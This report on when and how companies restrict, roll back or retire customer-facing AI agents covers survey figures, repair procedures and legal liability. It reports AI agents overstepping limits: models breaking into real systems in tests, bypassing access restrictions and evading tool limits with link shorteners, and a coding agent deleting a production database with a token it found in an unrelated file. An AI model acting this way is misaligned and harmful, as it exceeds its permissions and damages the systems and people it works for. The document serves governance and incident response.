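The restricted agent can no longer open the wrong record, so a month without disclosures does not show whether the updated model is sound. The frequency of calls blocked at the enforcement point is better evidence. If it has risen since the update, the fault is still there.

In this case the retailer should probably never lift the restriction. Even if the rate were back to one in 200,000, full access would leave the retailer only $8,000 a month better off. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 111,000 would take about 333,000 clean requests, or nearly 17 months' worth. The retailer would do better to persuade more customers to log in, which would recover some of the lost $18,000 without bringing back the risk.

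Retiring an agent makes sense when even its best restricted version earns less than the alternative. The restricted agent is worth $1.60 per request, so replacing it with a web form with fixed rules now makes sense if the form nets more than $1.60. Before the disclosure, the form had to net more than $2. A company should also retire an agent if nobody will take responsibility for it or if its supplier stops maintaining the model.

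A suspension needs an end date. Otherwise the agent can sit unused for months with working credentials because nobody wants to restore it or admit that the project has failed. The retailer could give the owner 30 days to restore, restrict or retire the agent, with retirement as the default.

### What Anthropic restricted in 2026

Few companies describe their rollback decisions in enough detail for others to learn from. Anthropic has described several, but they concern its internal tests and training rather than an agent working for customers.

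Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused part of its training after cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic and moved staff to security work, about 150 product engineers according to Fortune. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Axios notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped development altogether.

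The exit criteria are worth copying because a written test of when the work is done makes it harder for a team to justify returning early when it is under pressure to ship. The public accounts don't include the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

The second decision came in October 2026, when Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It gave its reasons in a report on four kinds of unintended action. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

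This was a restriction in the terms used here, because the evaluations continued with one fewer tool and customers could still use Claude. Anthropic's ban covered every internal evaluation, although it considered the October cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Such a broad ban can be sensible because nobody can list in advance every website where a model might do something foolish, and a narrower rule would have left gaps. But the ban makes the tests less realistic, since they no longer include the live web, where customers will use the model.

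It is too early to say whether the decision worked. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the company is also strengthening its monitoring and plans to publish reports on its models' behaviour more often. The October ban doesn't prove that the restrictions announced around the start of September failed, because the false murder tip in Philadelphia dates from July.

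### How many companies have rolled back an agent

Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 74% of companies had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that communicates with customers. Among companies that called their guardrails "fully mature", the figure was 81%. Sinch sells messaging and voice services to businesses, and its report concludes that companies need better communications infrastructure.

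Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers at companies with at least 1,000 employees. An outside panel recruited the respondents, who answered in January 2026. Some of their companies were only planning to use an agent, while 62% had one live.

It is less clear which companies the 74% covers. The main text of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* says it covers those that had reached production, which would mean that about 1,160 companies, or 46% of those surveyed, had rolled back an agent. But its landing page gives 75% for companies already in production, next to 74% with no such limit, as if the 74% covered everyone surveyed. In that case, about 72% of the companies without a live agent would have reported rolling one back, which is hard to believe unless they were counting pilots. This may just be careless wording, because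 another chapter applies the 75% to respondents who felt confident about their agents. It is safer to read the figure as roughly three-quarters of companies with a live agent, not of large companies in general.

The figures on reasons for rollback in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) have a similar problem. The text presents them as shares of the companies that rolled back, but the chart also includes the 24% that had no rollback and the 2% that didn't know, and all the figures together add up to about 100%. The percentages must therefore be shares of everyone who answered, so each reason was more common among companies that rolled back than the text implies.

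| Main reason for the rollback | Share of everyone who answered | Share of those that rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal or customer data | 31% | 42% |
| False statements by the agent, or risk to the brand | 22% | 30% |
| No way to find out what went wrong | 16% | 22% |
| Other | 4% | 5% |

Sinch also writes that the 74% "holds across every region", but the figures in its regional editions run from 63% in North America to 83% in Asia-Pacific. And the survey counts a company that suspended one of forty agents for an afternoon the same as one that retired its only agent for good.

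### Do better-governed companies fail more often?

Sinch explains the 81%, the survey's most surprising figure, by saying that companies with mature controls notice failures that others miss. Some evidence supports this. Technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders (77% against 69%), which suggests that people closer to the systems know of more rollbacks. Gartner analyst Greg Carlucci told Customer Experience Dive that he sees the high rate as almost a positive, because some faults appear only once customers use an agent.

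A simpler explanation is that mature companies run more agents. If every agent has a 20% chance of a rollback, a company with six agents has a 74% chance of at least one, and a company with eight has an 83% chance. One or two extra agents would account for the gap between 74% and 81%, even if mature companies were no better or worse at spotting faults.

The order of events could also be the reverse of what Sinch assumes. A company that has just leaked customer data will probably tighten its controls and may then describe them as mature. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026) found that 38% of engineering teams with a live agent spent most of their time on guardrails, compared with 29% of teams that hadn't launched yet. That is consistent with companies adding controls after use or failure, but the survey asked everyone once, in the same month, so it can't show which came first.

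Maturity here is also self-reported, and 90% of respondents said they were confident in their company's readiness. Sinch warns that confidence offers no protection, but it bases its argument for better infrastructure on a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deployment, and calls this a predictor of success.

Sinch's explanation, that mature companies see failures sooner, may still be partly right. To test it, a survey would have to count rollbacks per agent and ask how long each fault had lasted before anyone noticed. If the explanation is right, faults at mature companies should last less time and do less damage. Until somebody measures that, a company shouldn't treat a high rollback rate as proof of good monitoring, or a low one as proof of safe agents.

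Gartner forecasts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, but its May 2026 press release gives no data or method for the number. Sinch's higher percentage doesn't show that the forecast is right or has already been exceeded, because the two measure different things. Gartner's forecast covers agents in any part of a business that lose autonomy or leave service after an incident, while Sinch counted any rollback of an agent that talks to customers.

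### Why companies wait too long

The calculation above leaves out the money the retailer spent on building its agent, because it is gone whichever option the owner picks. People find this hard to accept. The head of customer service argued for the agent and signed its launch, so suspending it may feel like admitting a mistake. Thresholds written before launch help, because she can then follow a rule she agreed to when she had nothing to defend.

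Lost staff are a more practical obstacle. The table above values suspension at $0, which assumes that people can take over the work. If each request would take a clerk three minutes, the agent does the work of about six people. A retailer that has let them go can still switch the agent off, but about 670 customers a day will then wait for an answer. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* cites a 2025 Gartner analysis suggesting that companies were already reversing their moves to AI customer service and rehiring people.

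Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* reports that 35% of respondents named extra work for support staff as the biggest effect of a failure. The question was about a single conversation that goes wrong, for example because the agent responds slowly or loses track of the conversation. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the extra work when a whole agent goes out of service, which would be far greater.

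Companies come to depend more on an agent the longer they use it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products relied on either by then. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many systems are built around it. After a year, the finance team may be using the refund agent's records to forecast cash, and the warehouse may be using its notes to plan for returned kettles. If the register lists everything that relies on the agent, the owner can at least see what withdrawing it would disrupt. Restricting the agent instead would limit the disruption, since order lookups can continue while refunds stop.

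When it is unclear who can restrict, suspend or retire an agent, the company loses hours it could have used to contain the damage. The engineer waits for the owner, who waits for the lawyers, while the agent keeps working. The gap between Sinch's technical and business leaders suggests that executives with the power to retire an agent may also not have heard about its last two rollbacks.

Competition also discourages caution. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer that withdraws a model bears the cost at once, while less careful rivals pick up its customers. They suggest that developers include the right to restrict a model in their contracts. A deployer should check its contract for such a clause, because it lets the supplier withdraw the agent at short notice.

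### The case against rolling back too readily

A retailer that retired its agent after the first disclosure would probably lose a good one. An agent that makes one serious error in 200,000 requests is worth $40,000 a month but has a 70% chance of at least one disclosure in its first year, so this rule would retire most good agents within twelve months.

Employees who take over from an agent also make mistakes. If clerks sent a customer's details to the wrong person once in 100,000 requests, suspending the agent would cost the retailer $20,000 a month in disclosures. The restriction would still be the best choice, at about $26,000 on either estimate, because clerks would handle only 30% of the requests. But a company that assumes its employees make no mistakes will suspend its agent too often. Before launch, the retailer should measure how often its staff make the same errors as the agent.

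Taking an agent out of service at every false alarm does lasting damage. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high threshold for severe ones, because needless withdrawals harm both users and companies. Staff may also stop reporting near misses if every report leads to a week without the agent. They may turn to unapproved tools instead, which Gartner warns is a result of excessive restriction.

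The retailer can still pause its agent briefly without hesitation, provided that staff investigate quickly and restore the agent if they find nothing wrong. Where even a short pause is dangerous, as it may be in a hospital, the company needs a tested fallback before it gives every nurse on the ward a stop button.

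## Carrying out a rollback and repairing the damage

In the week described above, the refund agent handled 5,000 requests on an updated model and sent one customer's details to another. A circuit breaker halted it, and its owner decided to restart it with narrower access. Her staff now have to make that change without destroying evidence, paying anyone twice or reintroducing the fault.

### The order of work

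| Step | What the retailer does | Sign that the step is finished |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Stop new actions** | The enforcement point blocks every call, and new requests go to staff | No tool call gets through |
| **2. Settle unfinished tasks** | Staff complete or cancel each refund the agent had begun | The payment and order records agree |
| **3. Revoke access** | Security staff cancel the agent's credentials and those of any agent it started | A test call with each old credential fails |
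| **4. Preserve evidence** | Engineers copy the log, the memory, the queue and the exact version | A colleague can open the copies |
| **5. Return to a known good version** | Engineers restore a complete earlier version in the test environment | It passes the launch tests |
| **6. Find the affected actions** | Staff list everything the agent did since the fault could have begun | The list has a verdict on each action |
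| **7. Repair** | Staff reverse or offset the wrong actions | A second person has checked the repairs |
| **8. Notify** | The owner tells the affected customers, the supplier and any authority the law requires | Each has received a message |
| **9. Decide on return** | The owner and the risk staff agree whether and how the agent comes back | Both have signed |

Some steps overlap. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a data leak keeps running while staff search the log, so the retailer should report what it knows and add details later. If the retailer suspects an attacker, it should revoke access before resolving unfinished tasks, even if that leaves some refunds half paid. Engineers should also copy the memory before anyone edits it.

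The agent will have only a few refunds in progress when it stops, but another 50 may be waiting for a clerk's approval. Those requests should expire, because otherwise a clerk who clicks "approve" on Monday could release a payment that the faulty agent prepared on Friday. The retailer can prevent double payments by giving every refund its own number and having the payment service reject a second payment with the same number.

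Revoking an agent's access is harder if it can start other agents or schedule work for later. Cancelling its password may leave those other agents running on their own credentials, so the register should record which agent started which.

### How Knight Capital made its losses worse

Staff under pressure may skip straight to the fifth step. Knight Capital, a US broker, did so in 2012 with ordinary trading software. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC.

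Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the function that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work.

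From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades.

While SMARS was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. Early reports had put the loss at $440 million. The SEC didn't estimate how much of the loss the attempted repair caused. NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying most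 of the findings.

Removing the new code was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started on the day Knight began to use it. But the old code was safe only as long as no order carried the flag. If Knight had disconnected SMARS first, a wrong guess would have caused a delay but little other harm. The SEC found that staff had no procedure for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

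### What a version has to include

An agent's version is the whole combination of parts that worked together, so the retailer has to save all of them.

| Part | What to save | What can go wrong if staff restore everything else |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Its exact version and settings | The new model interprets the old instructions differently |
| **Instructions** | The full text, including the refund policy | Wording written for the new model confuses the old one |
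| **Tools** | Their versions and the values each accepts | The old model requests a tool that has since changed its name |
| **Memory** | A dated copy | Notes from the bad week still link a customer to somebody else's order |
| **Permissions** | What each credential opens, and every limit | The old model has access that nobody tested it with |

Restoring all five parts can also be a mistake. The old permissions let the agent open any customer's order, so the owner should keep the new, narrower credential whichever model she chooses. She should then have staff test the combination as a new version. Restoring the old memory erases a week of useful notes, such as a promise to call a customer back. Staff can copy these notes across after checking the requests they came from.

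Simple reversals often work. On 17 June 2026, a faulty configuration change made most of the leading models in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, unavailable for about 70 minutes. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026), engineers fixed the fault by reversing the change. They had one recent change to reverse, and customers could use the remaining models in the meantime.

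The old model may no longer be available. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that it would remove six models from Copilot, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with one exception for some individual subscribers. A company that buys a model directly from its developer may get more notice, but it should still know the withdrawal date of every model in its fallback version.

### Undoing a week of refunds

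Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. To repair those effects, the retailer can borrow the "saga", which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for database transactions that run too long to keep every record locked until they finish. A saga splits the work into steps, T₁, T₂ and so on, and gives each one a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the third step fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁.

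For the cracked kettle, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| **T₁.** Mark the refund as pending | **C₁.** Remove the mark |
| **T₂.** Pay $50 to the customer's card | **C₂.** Charge the $50 back |
| **T₃.** Mark the refund as paid | **C₃.** Mark it as reversed |
| **T₄.** Email the customer | None |

The email comes last, so the agent can't announce a refund that then fails. A compensating action doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. The customer may already have spent the $50, and her card statement will show two entries where there should have been none. Staff can also use the saga to finish the task. If the agent stopped after a correct payment, ordinary software can complete T₃ and T₄.

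The 5,000 requests in the bad week led to about 20,000 tool calls. A quarter of these were lookups, which changed nothing, although some may have opened the wrong order. The rest fall into three groups. The counts in the next table are invented, like the rest of the example, and assume the usual 1% rate of ordinary errors.

| Group | What the agent did | Mistakes staff find | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
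| **Reversible** | Updated 5,000 order records | 10 records with the wrong status | Restore the earlier value from the log |
| **Open to a compensating action** | Paid 4,500 refunds and refused 500 | 25 wrong refunds and 15 wrong refusals | Charge the money back, or pay the refund late |
| **Irreversible** | Sent 5,000 emails | 1 email with another customer's details | Tell both customers and ask the recipient to delete it |

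Sorting whole requests by whether they can be reversed wouldn't help the retailer much. Each request ended with an email, which can't be unsent, so all 5,000 would count as irreversible. But when an email announced a wrong decision, sending a correction removes most of the harm.

Finding the 51 mistakes may cost more than repairing them. Reading all 5,000 requests at three minutes each would take 250 hours and cost $15,000, while repairing the 50 ordinary errors would cost $2,500. Software should therefore do most of the searching. It can compare every refund with the price and card on the order, compare the order records with the payment service's records, and scan every email for details that don't belong to the recipient. Staff should also scan emails from earlier weeks, because they don't yet know whether the update caused the disclosure.

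These checks won't find valid claims that the agent refused. Clerks could read all 500 refusals in 25 hours for $1,500. That is more than the roughly $750 the 15 wrong refusals cost the retailer, but the retailer owes those customers their money. A cheaper option is to write to everyone who was refused and offer a second review.

The retailer may not want to reverse all 25 wrong refunds. If a customer received $50 by mistake and objects to paying it back, writing the money off will often cost less than arguing. If the $50 went to the wrong card, the retailer must pay the right customer whether or not it recovers the first payment.

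### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data.

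The agent encountered a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and nobody there had realised that it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored on that volume.

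PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients had no account in the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

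Railway recovered the deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data came back "apparently in full" and quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirmed the recovery.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on two points. Crane, writing before the recovery, believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Crane also says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

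Other customers can't count on the same outcome. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) asked Railway for help in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong volume with the same command. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane's post, by contrast, had more than 6.8 million views within days, and most customers can't plan on getting that much attention. A company needs its own backup, in an account that none of the agent's credentials can open, and should occasionally test the backup by restoring data from it.

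Crane also published the agent's "confession", which lists the safety rules it had broken. Like any model's stated reasoning, this is weak evidence of why it acted. Nobody had given the agent the token, so revoking only the agent's own credentials would have left the token working. After an incident like this, staff should revoke every credential the agent could have found.

The agent shouldn't carry out the repair either. Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. The retailer should write its compensating actions as ordinary code before launch and have people decide when to run them.

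### Designing for actions nobody can undo

A stop switch would not have saved PocketOS's database, because nobody can react in nine seconds. It would not have recalled the refund agent's email either. Stopping an agent only prevents later errors, so a company has to deal with irreversible ones when it designs the system.

The surest method is to make the agent unable to take the action. Prisma, which makes database software and was promoting its own product, argues that better warnings aren't enough and that an agent should be unable to start a catastrophic action. The limit has to be in the system that carries out the command, because a safeguard inside one tool wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent its command straight to the hosting company.

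If the agent does need the action, the company can delay it. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website, and it has extended the delay to deletion commands sent by software. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes a similar feature for Amazon's storage, where the customer sets the recovery period.

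A delay helps only if somebody notices the error in time and knows how to cancel the action. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until eight on Monday morning, a 48-hour window has already closed. In the Railway support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to access a deleted volume by detaching and reattaching it. Railway replied that the volume stays frozen during the 48 hours and is restored through a link emailed to the workspace's administrators, which doesn't help if the only administrator is on holiday.

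The retailer could hold each refund for a day before paying it. Customers would barely notice, because card refunds often take several days to arrive. In the bad week, though, only three or four of the 25 wrong refunds would still have been unpaid when the circuit breaker tripped. Delaying emails works better, because even a one-minute hold gives the automatic check for other customers' details time to run.

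### When a government withdraws the model

A company can also lose its agent without choosing to. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

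About two weeks later, the government allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also restored access to Fable 5 by 1 July. MarketScale puts the interruption at 19 days and reports that Anthropic had retrained the classifier that guards Fable 5 against misuse. Companies that returned to Fable 5 were therefore using a slightly different system from the one they had tested.

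Business customers had little time to respond. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot the same day and pointed users to the other Claude models. Companies using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their software had to stop early. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the ban.

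The order against Fable 5 was an easy test of companies' fallback plans, because the model had been on sale for only three days and few businesses can have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that had been processing refunds for a year would have done much more damage. Many businesses didn't adopt Fable 5 afterwards either, probably because the older Opus 4.8 is cheaper. In August, Fable 5 brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than Opus 4.8, according to spending data from 70,000 businesses reported by Gizmodo.

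### Substitute models and manual work

Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) advises companies to choose a substitute for each task according to its risk, rather than accept whatever model the supplier switches them to. It recommends pausing tasks that can't tolerate lower quality or different behaviour. Work that relied on abilities specific to the missing model may have to "fail back" to people.

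A substitute model is useful only if the company has tested it with its own instructions and tools. The retailer could send 1% of its requests, or 200 a month, to a second supplier's model year-round. This would show whether the model still works with the latest tools, but the sample would be too small to reveal much about its error rate. The second model should also come from a different developer, because an order or an outage may affect all of one developer's models.

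Open-weight models offer more protection against losing access, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that runs on the company's own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June, demand for Chinese models, many of them open, had overtaken demand for US models on the platform OpenRouter. A company that rents an open model through such a platform can still lose access to it. Running the model itself means having to secure and maintain it, which may be too much work for a retailer that wants to use it to process refunds.

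Deployers that buy a finished agent may not know which model it uses. Forrester's *Total Recall* recommends asking suppliers how they choose their models, when they change them and how customers will find out. More than one model can be involved. According to MarketScale, Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sessions.

The last fallback is manual work, which requires enough staff. At three minutes a request, the retailer's three refund clerks could handle 480 requests between them in an eight-hour day, while the agent normally handles 670. Even if the clerks worked every day and did nothing else, the backlog would grow by 190 requests a day and reach about 3,600 after 19 days. A web form with fixed rules could take the simplest cases. The retailer could also extend its return period so that no customer loses a refund by waiting in the queue.

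The three-minute estimate also depends on the clerks still knowing the work. After a year of seeing only the large refunds that the agent sends for approval, they may have forgotten how to find an order without its number, and new clerks may never have learned. The written procedure may describe screens that no longer exist. The clerks handle some refunds without the agent to keep up their skills, and the retailer can time these to check the estimate. If a request now takes six minutes, the clerks can handle only 240 a day and the backlog grows more than twice as fast.

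### Retiring an agent for good

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it, and nine years later the old code ruined a morning's trading. An agent can leave behind even more, including passwords, scheduled jobs, sub-agents, stored memory, and permissions in other companies' systems.

To retire the refund agent, the retailer should first use its register to find everything that depends on the agent, such as the finance team's cash forecast, and move each to another source. It should then finish or hand over the open requests before revoking every credential and deleting the agent's tools and code. The retailer should keep the register entry and mark it as retired so an investigator can later tell which agent made an old payment.

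The agent's memory needs more care because it may contain evidence as well as personal data. The retailer can move what it needs for unresolved claims to a restricted archive with a deletion date, and erase the rest. It should also ask the supplier to delete its own copies and confirm this in writing. For the next month, the enforcement point should raise an alarm if anything tries to use the agent's old identity, because this would mean that staff have missed something.

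### Rehearsing the repair

The retailer rehearsed stopping the agent before launch, but it should also rehearse the rest of the procedure, perhaps twice a year and after every major change. Engineers can plant 20 wrong refunds and one leaked address in a copy of the log, then see how many the staff find and how long they take. Engineers can also try to rebuild last month's version from the saved parts alone, which will quickly show whether a tool is missing or the supplier has withdrawn a model.

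Telukunta and colleagues' controls include fault-injection drills, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure to test whether the safeguards work. They classify 82% of documented agent failures in live use as involving several layers, such as the agent itself and the people overseeing it. A good drill therefore combines problems, for example by having the agent start paying the wrong cards while the order database is down and the owner is on a flight.

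Drills can also cause losses. In October 2011, ten months before its trading failure, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The retailer should add a similar check to confirm after each drill that its planted refunds are gone and that the live agent has the right version, credentials and memory.

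## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

If a retailer's refund agent sends a customer's details to a stranger, the customer can claim compensation from the retailer because that is the company she dealt with. The retailer can then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but it often recovers only a small part.

### Why the agent can't be liable

Only a person can owe money or be sued, and the law counts companies as persons but not software. An agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless. Lawmakers could give AI systems legal personality, as they did with companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a state bill, quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that this could let companies that profit from AI escape liability for the harm it does.

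The law of principal and agent may offer another route to liability. A shop assistant who agrees to a refund binds the shop if the shop authorised her to approve refunds, or gave customers good reason to think she was authorised (apparent authority). Apparent authority applies well to software, because a retailer that lets an agent on its website approve refunds gives customers good reason to rely on those approvals. But if the agent promised a $5,000 refund for a $50 kettle, the retailer could probably refuse to pay, because no reasonable customer would believe the promise.

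Most US states reach a similar result by statute. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did.

Other parts of agency law don't carry over to AI agents. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the people she misled, which software can't do. Employers are also liable for their employees' negligence, but software can't be negligent in the legal sense, so a claimant usually has to show that the company itself was careless, for instance in how it tested the agent. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that courts close this gap by treating algorithms as employees when they decide whether a company is liable.

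### What a claimant has to prove

One mistake can support several claims. The rules differ between countries, but the main elements are similar.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | The retailer broke a binding promise and this caused a loss. Carelessness usually doesn't matter | The agent refuses a refund that the retailer's terms promise |
| **Negligence** | The retailer owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and caused a loss of a kind the law compensates | The retailer never tested whether the agent confuses customers |
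| **Negligent misrepresentation** | The retailer owed a duty of care and carelessly gave false information, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money | The agent says a customer has 60 days to return a kettle, when she has 30 |
| **Product liability** | A defective product caused injury or certain other kinds of damage. Carelessness doesn't matter | An agent that controls a smart kettle starts a fire |
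| **Discrimination** | The company treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic, or used a neutral rule that disadvantaged a protected group without enough justification | The agent refuses more claims from customers with foreign names |
| **Data protection (GDPR)** | The company broke the GDPR and this caused damage, which can include distress | The agent emails a customer's address to a stranger |

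A contract claim is usually the easiest for a customer, because she only has to compare what the retailer promised with what it did. A negligence claim is much harder, because the evidence is in the retailer's files and courts in many countries rarely compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The retailer could also defeat a negligence claim by showing that it had tested and monitored the agent properly, since human clerks make mistakes too.

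The GDPR is the best route to compensation for the leaked address. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must have suffered damage, not just a breach of the rules, but that the damage needn't reach any minimum level of seriousness. It also held that the company has to prove its security was appropriate. These rulings bind courts throughout the EU. A data protection authority can fine the company in addition to any compensation.

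### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. When he applied, the airline said he should have requested the fare before flying. It argued that he could have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal also found that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including about C$651 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

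The case is famous for the argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's summary of the airline's position, though press reports often attribute them to the airline itself. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot told customers.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* binds only the two parties. Other courts, even in British Columbia, may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The case concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, whereas an agent might book the wrong ticket itself, but the same reasoning should apply to an agent at least as strongly. A retailer therefore can't rely on having the right refund policy elsewhere on its site to excuse an agent that contradicts it.

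### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue, when the injured person sues, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now California Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The law leaves other defences in place. A defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was partly at fault. The retailer could therefore argue that a faulty update from its supplier caused the disclosure, but not that the agent made the decision by itself.

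TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text expressly preserves these defences, which resolves most of that objection.

The law probably changes few outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the banned argument, and claimants still have to prove every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that it would not make anyone's case easier to prove.

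The defences that AB 316 preserves may still allow a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, even though it can't argue that the agent acted alone. Courts will have to decide how specific the foresight must be. Few people could predict the exact email in which an agent would disclose a customer's address, but anyone who lets an agent read every customer's orders can foresee that it might disclose one. AB 316 binds only courts applying California law.

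### When the supplier is the legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a US federal court in California, tests whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination along with its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

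In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. US employment law applies to employers and their agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants. "Agent" here means the company Workday, not its software. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join.

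In both orders, the judge ruled on whether the claims may go forward and did not find that the software discriminates. Because these are a trial judge's decisions, they are persuasive for other courts but not binding on them. If the theory succeeds, rejected applicants will be able to sue the supplier directly, but the employers won't be released from liability. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants should assume it is still responsible for the results.

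### What the EU's new product rules cover

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It counts software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

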